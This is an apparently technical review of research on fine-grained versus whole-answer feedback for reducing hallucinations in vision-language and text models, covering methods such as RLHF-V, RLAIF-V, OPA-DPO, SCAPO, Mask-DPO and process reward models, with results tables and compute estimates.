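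LLaVA-RLHF used only whole-answer feedback. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked workers which of two answers had fewer hallucinations and, if they tied, which was more helpful. They collected 10,000 preferences for $3,000, trained a reward model on them and ran PPO with low-rank adapters on 72,000 prompts. The reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, so they gave it human-written image captions to check against. They also penalized length, because RLHF tended to lengthen answers, and longer answers contained more hallucinations.

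At 30 cents each, 2,200 rankings cost $660. Having labellers make 200 corrections instead would be cheaper if each correction cost less than $3.30, and would halve the labelling cost at $1.65 each.

However, the corrections and rankings differ in more than granularity. The corrected answers came from Muffin, the model in training, whereas the ranked answers came from a different model with different tendencies and errors. A correction also supplies the right answer, whereas a labeller ranking two descriptions that both miscount the dogs can only choose between wrong answers.

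How much corrections help seems to depend heavily on which model wrote the original answers. When Yu and colleagues used corrections to Muffin's answers to train LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% when they trained Muffin on them.

### Training on the model's own answers

Much of the same research group tested this directly a few months later in *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They used the prompts from the RLHF-V data to train the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5 in three ways. Before this training, the model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 54.5%. Training on the original human corrections reduced it to 28.5%, while training on pairs of LLaVA's own answers, ranked by another AI model, reduced it to 10.1%. When they kept the AI-labelled data but replaced the preferred answers with the human-written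 ones, the rate was 25.7%. The human corrections therefore helped, but much less than rankings of the model's own answers.

*RLAIF-V* suggests that human corrections add superficial differences in style, which the model learns along with the facts. Two answers sampled from the same model and prompt are more alike in style, so the difference in accuracy is clearer. The human corrections were also made to answers from other models, whose errors have only limited overlap with those typical of LLaVA 1.5.

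Fine-grained feedback can still be useful. The AI labeller in *RLAIF-V* checks each claim in an answer using yes/no questions and prefers the answer with fewer false claims. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on the whole pair.

When the labeller gave each answer an overall rating, people agreed with 66.7% of its preferences, and training on them barely helped, leaving a hallucination rate of 53.1% on Object HalBench. When the same labeller judged each claim separately, agreement rose to 96.7% and the hallucination rate fell to 20.6%. An existing set of preferences from GPT-4V had 92.3% agreement, and training on the same amount of this data gave a rate of 37.9%. Judging claims separately helps here because it makes the ranking of answers more accurate, even though the training signal doesn't identify which claim was false.

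The full method ran for four rounds, each with new answers to 4,000 instructions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a 34-billion-parameter labeller checked the answers. On eight A100s, collecting the data took 48 hours and training took six, for a total of 432 GPU-hours. LLaVA 1.5 builds on Llama 2, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports 184,320 A100-hours for pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model. The feedback stage used 0.23% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, and its training step alone used 0.03%.

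The rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, and the rate on the same 146-item human evaluation fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. For OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model that served as its own labeller, the Object HalBench rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. Data collection for OmniLMM took 50 hours and training took eight, for a total of 464 GPU-hours.

### Learning from corrections with DPO

Ranking a model's own answers also has a weakness, because both answers may contain the same error. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the corrections while making them easier to learn. They argue that DPO has trouble with text the model would almost never write, because its loss measures relative changes in probability.

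DPO updates can almost stop while the model is still very unlikely to give the correct answer. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct answer from one in a billion, under the reference model, to one in 100,000. The ratio is 10,000, and its natural logarithm is 9.2. With β at 0.5 and the probability of the wrong answer unchanged, the implied reward for the correct answer rises by 4.6. DPO multiplies each update by a factor that shrinks as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, and in this example the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

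The argument is strongest when the probability is close to zero. Models can still learn from human corrections, since RLHF-V reduced object errors. But Yang and colleagues found that DPO alone hardly changed the probabilities of 200 heavily revised answers.

The OPA-DPO method adds a step before DPO. The model writes an answer, and GPT-4V scores each sentence and makes small corrections. A short round of supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, on the corrected answers and reference answers, then makes the corrections more likely. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. The DPO stage gives more weight to sentences with serious errors. It also compares each answer's probability given the original image with its probability when 30% of the pixels are masked, so that the model learns to use the image.

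They trained on 4,800 examples and tested on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object labels. The table shows the share of answers that contained a hallucination.

| Version | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, unchanged | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Full OPA-DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Without sentence-level weights | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Without the supervised step | 22.6% | 27.5% |

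Removing the supervised step raises the rate by 11 to 15 percentage points, whereas removing the weights raises it by only one or two. On Object HalBench, the weights lower the rate by two to four points. In the RLHF-V results, too, the choice of training data mattered far more than extra weight on the errors.

The compute is again tiny. DPO processes five combinations of answer and image per example, four times. At an assumed 750 tokens per combination, the procedure takes about 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP for the smaller model, or eight A100-hours at 40% utilisation, excluding GPT-4V's labelling. The next table compares the three methods.

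| Method and base model | Feedback data | A100-hours | Share of language model's pre-training | Object HalBench before | Object HalBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, Muffin 13B | 1,400 human-corrected answers | Under 8 | Under 0.006% | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| RLAIF-V, LLaVA 1.5 7B | AI-ranked answers to 16,000 instructions | 432, including labelling | 0.23% | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| OPA-DPO, LLaVA 1.5 7B | 4,800 AI-corrected answers | About 8 (estimate), without labelling | 0.004% | 55.7% | 13.0% |

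Small differences in the last column mean little. When Yang and colleagues tested the published RLAIF-V model themselves, they measured 16.0% instead of 10.5%, a gap larger than any effect of the weights.

Research in 2026 continues to refine where the loss applies. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) edits a visual detail and, in one part of its loss, counts only the tokens that describe it. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) adds one term for the words that contain the answer and another for every token. Many other methods weight tokens by how strongly the model's predictions depend on the image. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues object that this reinforces details the model already recognizes well and neglects the ones it misses. They use the model's uncertainty about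 each token instead. *DA-DPO* (2026) gives more weight to difficult pairs rather than to particular tokens, and uses existing models to estimate the difficulty without further training.

### Fewer errors or fewer statements

A model can reduce its hallucination rate by saying less. On AMBER, OPA-DPO lowered the percentage of the smaller LLaVA model's object mentions that were false from 7.7% to 2.2%, but the model also mentioned fewer of the real objects, 47.9% compared with 51.6% before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model becomes slightly conservative and may leave out ambiguous details.

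Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, combine the two measures into a Caption Score:

score = 2 · (1 − h) · c / ((1 − h) + c),

where h is the share of mentioned objects that are false and c is the share of real objects that the description covers. Applied to the figures above, the formula gives 66.2 for the unchanged LLaVA model and 64.3 for OPA-DPO. RLAIF-V, with 3.0% false mentions and 50.4% coverage, scores 66.3. By this measure, neither method made the descriptions better overall.

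The formula reflects one judgement of what matters. At typical values, raising coverage by one percentage point increases the score more than twice as much as reducing false mentions by one point. Someone who relies on a model to describe a medical image might prefer the opposite weighting.

### Results on current base models

Long and colleagues provide the most direct test on a recent model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with SCAPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives each sub-sentence its own reward. A sub-sentence gets −1 if it mentions any object that is not in the image. Otherwise, it gets +1 if it mentions a new object, 0 if it only repeats objects already mentioned, and −0.1 if it names no object that the program can check. Every token in the sub-sentence receives that reward as its advantage, so a false statement doesn't lower the reward for correct ones elsewhere in the answer.

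The rewards come from a table that records whether each of 160 types of object appears in each of 5,000 COCO images. Filling in the table took 800,000 yes/no questions to a 27-billion-parameter model, before any corrections. The training run produced about 320,000 answers with roughly five checkable objects each, so checking every mention during training would have taken about twice as many questions. Further runs can reuse the table without any new questions to the model.

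If we assume 700 tokens per question and 600 per training answer, filling in the table takes about 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP and training takes about 1.3 × 10^19. The total is 0.006% of the compute needed to pre-train the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on 15 trillion tokens. As in RLAIF-V, labelling takes more compute than training.

Long and colleagues trained the same model with several other methods. The AI-labelled data for DPO and OPA-DPO came from Qwen2.5-VL's own answers, and GRPO used the same object table as SCAPO.

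| Method | Feedback | Caption Score, AMBER | Caption Score, COCO with 160 object types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, unchanged | – | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| DPO | Whole answers | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| OPA-DPO | Corrections with sentence weights | 67.8 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | One reward per answer | 69.9 | 51.4 |
| SCAPO | One reward per sub-sentence | 82.8 | 78.7 |

The correction method that worked well on LLaVA made the newer model worse by this measure, while ordinary DPO improved it. GRPO also made it worse, because the model learned to say less. In a separate test that breaks detailed descriptions into single facts, answers contained an average of 31.7 facts after GRPO, down from 41.6. SCAPO kept the number of facts about the same and made the descriptions more accurate.

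GRPO's failure depends on what the reward counts as well as on granularity. In another experiment, when Long and colleagues rewarded whole answers for the Caption Score, which includes coverage, the model mentioned more real objects, but its hallucination rate rose to 17%. SCAPO also uses its rewards directly, without subtracting a group average as GRPO does, so the size of the unit is not the only difference between the two methods.

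Finer feedback was not always better. Rewarding each object mention separately made training unstable, and both coverage and hallucinations increased. Long and colleagues attribute this to breaking up units of meaning.

Most of SCAPO's gain is in coverage, which rose from 64.0% to 73.2% on AMBER, while the share of false mentions barely changed (4.9% to 4.8%). False mentions fell more clearly on COCO with 160 object types (11.8% to 9.4%) and on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 varied questions (39.6% to 33.3% of answers). The paper also reports that accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 83.9% to 87.4%, but the unchanged model reaches 86.9% if it first writes a description of the image, so the training itself added only half a percentage point.

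SCAPO's reward also covers fewer kinds of error than RLHF-V's human corrections. It checks only whether an object is present, so "Two brown dogs lie at her feet" would earn +1 even though there is only one dog. Most of the RLHF-V corrections concerned other kinds of error, which the table mostly cannot detect. The table may also contain errors. For each object type, people checked random samples of 30 images until a sample had no mistakes. But 76 of the 160 types appear in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, so many samples would have contained no example of the object.

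On the newer Qwen3-VL, SCAPO raised the Caption Score on AMBER from 76.0 to 78.8, less than half the gain on Qwen2.5-VL. Finer feedback can therefore still help current open models of this size, mainly by letting them describe more without making more errors, but the evidence comes from one team using its own metric. None of these experiments repeats RLHF-V's comparison of human corrections and human rankings on a current model, so the elevenfold reduction in labels it found remains a 2023 result for Muffin.

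## Sentence-level and token-level rewards for factual text

The effect of granularity is easier to isolate in the text experiments than in the image experiments, because several teams kept the same judgements and changed only which part of the answer received the reward. Finer rewards usually did better, often by a few percentage points. But some of the largest reductions in hallucinations came from a single reward for the whole answer.

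### The combined reward formula

The study by Wu and colleagues dates from June 2023, when most RLHF used one preference score per answer. Their reward at token t is

reward(t) = Σ_k w_k · R_k(t) − β log (π / π_ref).

The sum runs over the reward models. R_k(t) is the score that reward model k gives to the segment ending at token t, or zero if no segment ends there, and w_k is that model's weight. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

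For long answers to questions, the relevance and factuality models give each segment +1 or −1. The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. If a sentence in the middle of an answer is relevant but false, its last token receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, before the penalty.

### Toxicity, one sentence at a time

The toxicity experiment comes close to isolating the effect of where the reward is placed. GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019 with fewer than a billion parameters, continued prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. An outside classifier rated the toxicity of the text from 0 to 1. In the holistic version, the reward was one minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the finer version, each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity score, so a sentence that raised the score received a negative reward.

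Suppose the toxicity is 0 before the text begins, 0.1 after one sentence, 0.6 after two and 0.5 after three. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5, while the holistic reward is 0.5. The holistic reward is always 1 higher than the sum of the sentence rewards, so both rank complete texts in the same order. The sentence rewards only add information about which sentence caused the toxicity.

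| GPT-2 large | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among each prompt's four continuations, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent text. The finer reward also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps. Each run generated 200,000 short texts and took about 22 hours on two A100s, or 44 GPU-hours.

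Wu and colleagues tuned the two methods separately and chose different settings, including a β of 0.3 for the holistic reward and 0.1 for the finer one. These differences may explain part of the gap. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so the finer reward needed few extra calls to the classifier.

### Three reward models for long answers

The question-answering experiment used T5-large, a Google model about the size of GPT-2 large. Each question came with Wikipedia passages, and a statement counted as false if the passages didn't support it. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large on 1,000 example answers. Workers then marked errors in its answers to about 2,850 other questions. For the holistic version, the same workers compared four answers to each question.

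| Automatic score | After SFT | Holistic RLHF | Fine-grained RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences without a factual error | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% |
| Sub-sentences without irrelevant or repetitive text | 51.3% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Completeness | −0.053 | 0.101 | 0.139 |

These scores favour the fine-grained model because they come from the same three reward models that trained it. The factuality model also classifies only 77.8% of sentences correctly. The human evaluation of 200 answers is therefore better evidence. Workers found fewer factual errors in the fine-grained model's answers. They judged those answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

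The overall preference was less clear. Workers preferred the fine-grained model in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the holistic one in 24.5% (49 answers), with ties in the other 45%. If workers had chosen at random, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time. But even a tie would be a reasonable result for finer feedback, because the holistic model had trained on this same kind of judgement.

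The holistic reward model predicted the workers' preferences only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, whereas the completeness model picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific error. But the holistic model's low accuracy also means the experiment compared finer rewards with a barely informative one, and a larger set of preferences might have narrowed the gap.

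### What the finer rewards cost

Either kind of feedback took a worker about six minutes per question, so labels for the 2,850 questions cost about $4,700 in both cases. The finer feedback did add some compute:

| A100-hours | Holistic | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model or models | 4 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30 | About 30.3 |
| Total | 34 | About 37 |

Reinforcement learning took only about 1% longer with three reward models, because they were small and processed short, finished answers. Most of the 10% increase in the total came from training the extra reward models. At $1.50 an hour, the increase is about $5, or 0.1% of the labelling cost. The totals exclude the search for good settings.

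Wu and colleagues still list the extra compute as a major limitation, because several reward models need more time and memory than one. Their 1% figure applies only to this experiment. With three reward models as large as the language model, the increase would be 20% by the earlier count.

### Competition between rewards

Separate rewards for relevance and factual accuracy can conflict, because irrelevant text is often true and a model can avoid factual errors by copying passages from Wikipedia. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. The share of sentences without a factual error rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, but the share of relevant sub-sentences fell from 63.7% to 42.5%.

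Removing a reward model had larger effects. Without the relevance model, the answers became about three quarters longer and included long stretches copied from the passages. Without the factuality model, T5-large tended to answer directly without using the passages, and the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 82.5% to 64.0%.

Developers can use the reward weights to choose between short and detailed answers without collecting new labels. But the weights need tuning, and each combination requires another training run. A higher score for factuality alone is weak evidence that the answers improved, since a model can raise it by copying.

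### The same claim checks at three levels

Wen and colleagues repeated their comparison of rewards per answer, per sentence and per claim on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average share of supported claims for both models.

| Placement of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Whole answer | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% |
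| Claim | 66.8% | 68.6% |

Claim-level rewards more than doubled the gain for Qwen and raised it from 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points for Llama. The amount of checking stayed the same, so this is good evidence that where the rewards are applied matters. The results are still somewhat uncertain because the paper reports one score per setting and no range across repeated runs.

The pattern also varies between tests. For Llama, sentence rewards did slightly better than claim rewards on SQuADv2, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles (78.9% against 78.6%). Claim rewards did better on biographies, but the model trained with them answered only 79% of the prompts, compared with 92% for the model trained with sentence rewards.

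The size of the penalties helps explain this caution. For Llama, a correct claim earns 0.2 and a wrong one loses 2.2, before adjustments for importance. A claim therefore has a positive expected reward only if its probability of being correct is above

2.2 / (2.2 + 0.2) = 92%.

For Qwen, the values are 0.45 and 1.7, which gives a threshold of 79%. A second reward for informative sentences lowers these thresholds in practice. Even so, correct facts in Qwen's biographies fell from 20.9 to 17.5 per answer, while false ones fell from 23.1 to 15.5. A different ratio of penalty to reward could change how much detail the model gives, even at the same granularity.

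### Leaving sentences out of DPO

Ordinary DPO compares whole answers, so it can reward false sentences and penalize true ones. Suppose the better answer has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the worse answer has four true and six false. DPO trains the model to make the two false sentences in the better answer more likely and the four true ones in the worse answer less likely, so six of the 20 sentences push the model in the wrong direction.

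*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes those six from the loss. It sums log (π / π_ref) over only the true sentences of the better answer and the false sentences of the worse one. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of its own answers and compared their method with ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs. They used an AI annotator, ANAH-v2, both to label the sentences for training and to evaluate the results. FActScore, which they did not use in training, is a more independent check.

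| Training | Correct sentences, ANAH-v2 | Correct facts, FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO on whole answers | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask added nine percentage points as measured by the annotator used in training, but only two as measured by FActScore. The smaller gain is the safer estimate. The choice of training answers mattered more. When Gu and colleagues trained on answers from another model, InternLM2-7B, instead of the model's own, the two scores fell to 59.4% and 21.3%, a loss about twice as large as the mask's benefit. Training on the model's own answers was also important in the image experiments.

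The mask needs almost no extra compute because the program already uses the sentence labels to choose the pairs, but producing those labels takes much more. Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, or about 257,000 answers. If each answer had five sentences, the annotator judged roughly 1.3 million sentences. Labelling them would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP if the annotator has 7 billion parameters and processes 800 tokens per sentence. Assuming 300 tokens per answer, that is more than six times as much compute as generating the answers and training on the selected pairs.

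Rewarding tokens instead of sentences made the results worse. Gu and colleagues tested SePO, which estimates a reward for each token and trains on selected tokens. It reached only 58.5% on the ANAH-v2 score, ten points below ordinary DPO. They suggest that the token rewards were inaccurate because the model that estimated them had not been trained for this task. They expect good phrase labels to improve on sentence labels, but had no annotator that could label phrases.

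Mask-DPO also lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 52.7% to 47.7%, and two coding scores by one to two points. Two other reasoning scores rose.

### One reward for the whole answer

Chen and colleagues at Meta checked every claim but combined the results into one reward per answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, then trained it with GRPO. The reward came from VeriScore, a method that checks claims against Google search results. The share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, averaged over six sets of questions.

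Their main model's reward uses only precision and relevance, omitting the detail term from the earlier formula. The table shows why this choice matters. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
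| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model trained for precision and detail is the best in the table when judged only by its claims, but it has the lowest win rate. Its answers contained many true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to the reward removed most of this problem without making the reward denser.

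Eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter judge checked claims on 32 H100s, while training used another 32 and answer generation used eight. The run covered about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. At 40 claims per answer and 800 tokens per check, judging takes roughly 7 × 10^19 FLOP. That is more than 50 times the compute for the 8-billion-parameter model if it writes 1,000 tokens per prompt, but about 0.01% of the compute for pre-training such a model on 15 trillion tokens.

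The Meta team, Wen and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues all trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on questions asking for biographies. The compute figures in the last two rows are estimates that assume 40% utilisation.

| Method | Unit of reward | Correct share before | Correct share after | Correct facts per answer before | Correct facts per answer after | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Claim | 48.7% | 55.8% | 17.6 | 17.3 | Under 24 GPU-hours |
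| Gu and colleagues | Sentence | 30.3% | 39.4% | 16.8 | 12.2 | About 40 A100-hours |
| Chen and colleagues | Whole answer | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 | About 160 A100-hours |

The coarsest reward, which scores the whole answer, produced the largest gain and was the only one to increase the number of correct facts, so a sparse reward clearly doesn't prevent a large improvement. The comparison can't show that whole-answer rewards are better, because the Meta team also used a larger judge, more compute and a model that reasons before it answers. The results also depend strongly on the checker, since the same untrained model scored anywhere from 25.9% to 48.7% with different checkers.

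### Binary rewards

An even simpler reward can work well. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction with retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the verifier.

The binary reward reduced the share of false claims in the larger model's long answers by about 39% in relative terms, compared with about 32% for a graded reward based on VeriScore. For the smaller model, the reductions were 43.0% and 29.1%. The binary reward also harmed general helpfulness much less. The larger model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with the graded one. The number of correct claims in long answers stayed nearly the same.

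The binary check also needs less compute than checking each claim separately. The verifier processes the answer once, with eight document passages of 512 tokens, or about 4,600 tokens if the answer has 500. Checking 20 claims separately, each with four passages of 256 tokens, takes about 22,000. Chen, Asai and colleagues measured a two- to fourfold speedup in checking. They also collected the documents before training, so the run needed no new web searches.

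This experiment compares a binary reward with a graded one, but both apply to the whole answer, so it doesn't contradict the finding that rewarding individual claims helps. The rewards also differ in more than scale. The binary verifier checks only for contradictions, whereas VeriScore requires evidence for each claim. The graded reward also appears to have lacked the relevance term that prevented a loss of helpfulness in Meta's experiment.

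### Why less detail in the reward can help

Reward hacking is one reason a binary reward can do better than one based on precision. Suppose an answer contains six true claims and four false ones, so its precision is 60%. Adding ten safe but unhelpful facts raises precision to 80% without removing any errors. A binary reward stays at zero until the model removes all four errors, so padding does not increase it. Another solution is to add separate rewards for quality. Li and colleagues, whose checklist method also targets long factual answers, use a general preference score and a penalty for excessive length.

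A binary reward can also work better when the judge is noisy. Suppose all eight answers in a GRPO group are equally accurate, but an imperfect checker gives four of them 0.82 and four 0.78. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.02, so the advantages become +1 and −1. The model learns from the checker's noise as strongly as it would from a real difference. If a binary verifier gives all eight answers the same result, the group has no effect. The Meta team used a version of GRPO without this division, so small differences in reward stay small.

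Binary rewards are also noisy. If a checker examines claims one by one and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones, an answer with 20 claims, all true, has a 33% chance of receiving a reward of zero. Looking for contradictions in one pass avoids 20 separate chances of a false alarm but may miss errors that a closer check would find.

Dense rewards also make noise worse because a claim-level reward applies the full penalty to a true statement that the judge wrongly marks as false, while the same error changes a whole-answer average only slightly. With the weaker judge that Wen and colleagues tried, Qwen scored 64.3% after claim-level training, compared with 65.1% after training on one reward per answer with Qwen as its own judge. The accuracy of the judgements can therefore matter more than whether rewards are given per claim or per answer.

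A binary reward may also encourage shorter answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of being entirely correct, and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. Each extra claim therefore lowers the expected reward, even if it is probably true and useful. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely partly on the penalty for drifting from the original model to keep answers detailed, and their results suggest that this worked.

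For short questions, giving less information can be appropriate. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model answered "I don't know" more often and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known facts. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the prompt required a best guess, so the training mostly changed when the model answered and had little effect on its factual knowledge.

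On difficult questions, a binary reward may provide too little to learn from. If only 5% of answers earn a reward, 66% of groups of eight contain no rewarded answer and have no effect on training. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) argues that binary rewards make updates highly variable, and adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct final answer. A wrong answer with mostly true steps then gets partial credit. But because the step scores are averaged into one number for the whole answer, the reward doesn't show the model which step was false.

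Granularity, grading and the accuracy of the judge are therefore separate choices. Experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, which kept the labels or labelling method fixed, provide the best evidence for placing rewards on smaller spans of text. Neither group tested a binary reward, and Chen, Asai and colleagues did not test placing rewards on individual claims. A direct comparison would need the same judge, prompts and compute for all three kinds of reward.

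### Rewards from a model's internal features

Outside judges take much of the compute in factuality training. A model's own activations, the intermediate values it calculates as it processes text, may offer a signal that takes less compute. Researchers have used activations to detect hallucinations after generation or to steer a model's output. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) instead explores such signals as a reward during training.

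Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Features as Rewards* on Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. Their method uses probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web searches.

One probe locates each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that it is false. If that probability is high, Gemma receives a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. Further probes then score the retraction or correction. The reward is that score multiplied by the original Gemma model's ratings for legibility and relevance. The feedback concerns one claim at a time, but the reward applies to the short retraction or correction, not to the original sentence.

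During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma can't increase its reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly. Scoring a repair this way costs about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini with web search. The initial Gemini labels are still necessary, so the method saves most when many rollouts reuse the same probes.

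The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that reduction requires extra computation each time someone uses the model. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less in its original answers. Another 35 came from inserting repairs into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which helped it avoid later errors, and 13 from the repairs fixing existing errors. The system also generated 32 possible repairs for each suspicious claim and used the probes to choose the best one.

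The trained system reduced hallucinations by 31% without inserting repairs during writing. The untrained model achieved a similar reduction with the same probes when it could insert repairs as it wrote. The probes were therefore useful even without training, though training added to the result. Prasad and colleagues report that standard benchmark performance stayed stable, so feedback that took less compute caused no obvious loss of general ability. However, for a developer who wants fewer hallucinations without monitoring every answer, the relevant reduction is closer to 10% than to 58%.

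## Feedback on each step of a reasoning chain

Checking a factual claim requires documents, web searches or a trained probe, whereas automatically checking a final answer in mathematics takes almost no compute. But checking only the final answer doesn't show where a solution went wrong, or whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning. Feedback on each step shows both, but is much harder to obtain.

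### One wrong step

Suppose a teacher has 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 15 pencils and divides the rest equally among 3 pupils. A model works out how many each pupil gets:

1. 4 × 12 = 48 pencils.
2. 48 − 15 = 36 pencils are left.
3. 36 / 3 = 12, so each pupil gets 12.

The second step is wrong because 48 − 15 is 33. The right final answer is 11. An outcome reward model learns only from the result. The label for this solution is "incorrect", and the model learns to predict a single probability that the whole solution is right.

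A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. Here the labels are "correct" for step 1 and "incorrect" for step 2. Step 3 has no clear label, because the division is right but starts from a wrong number. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to record only the position of the first wrong step and train the reward model to give that position the highest probability it can. If the reward model gives step 1 a 95% chance of being correct and step 2 a 90% chance of being incorrect, the probability it gives to the first error being at step 2 is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

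If the model had made a second mistake and written 36 / 3 = 11, its final answer would have been right. Outcome feedback would then have rewarded both mistakes, while process feedback would still have penalized step 2.

### 800,000 human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of the two kinds of reward model. People labelled the steps of maths solutions from a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, and nearly always stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Davidson and colleagues based their estimate of an eightfold compute-equivalent gain on this study.

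The OpenAI team used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the solution with the highest score counted as the answer. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying together its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. Its choices were right on 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model had trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process reward model, but it did only slightly better than a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer.

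The team also tested both on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pre-training, this time with 100 solutions per question.

| Test | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
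| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome reward model did worse than voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead comes from the AMC competition problems. The process reward model did best on every test.

If the generator and the process reward model each have N parameters, writing and scoring a solution takes 4N operations per token, and training on one takes 6N. The process reward model was trained twice on each of its 75,000 solutions. By this count, answering about 120 problems, choosing among 1,860 solutions for each, took as much compute as that training.

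The large models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with models pre-trained with about 200 times less compute. The large process reward model supplied the labels in place of people. The small reward models all trained on the same solutions, with one of three kinds of label: step labels from the large model, whole-solution labels from the large model, or an automatic check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second, because they marked solutions as wrong when bad reasoning led to the right answer. The same model supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, so the gap between their results shows that knowing where the error is helps.

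Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found no difference in final accuracy between process and outcome supervision on grade-school maths. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of process supervision in that study, since in their own results a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

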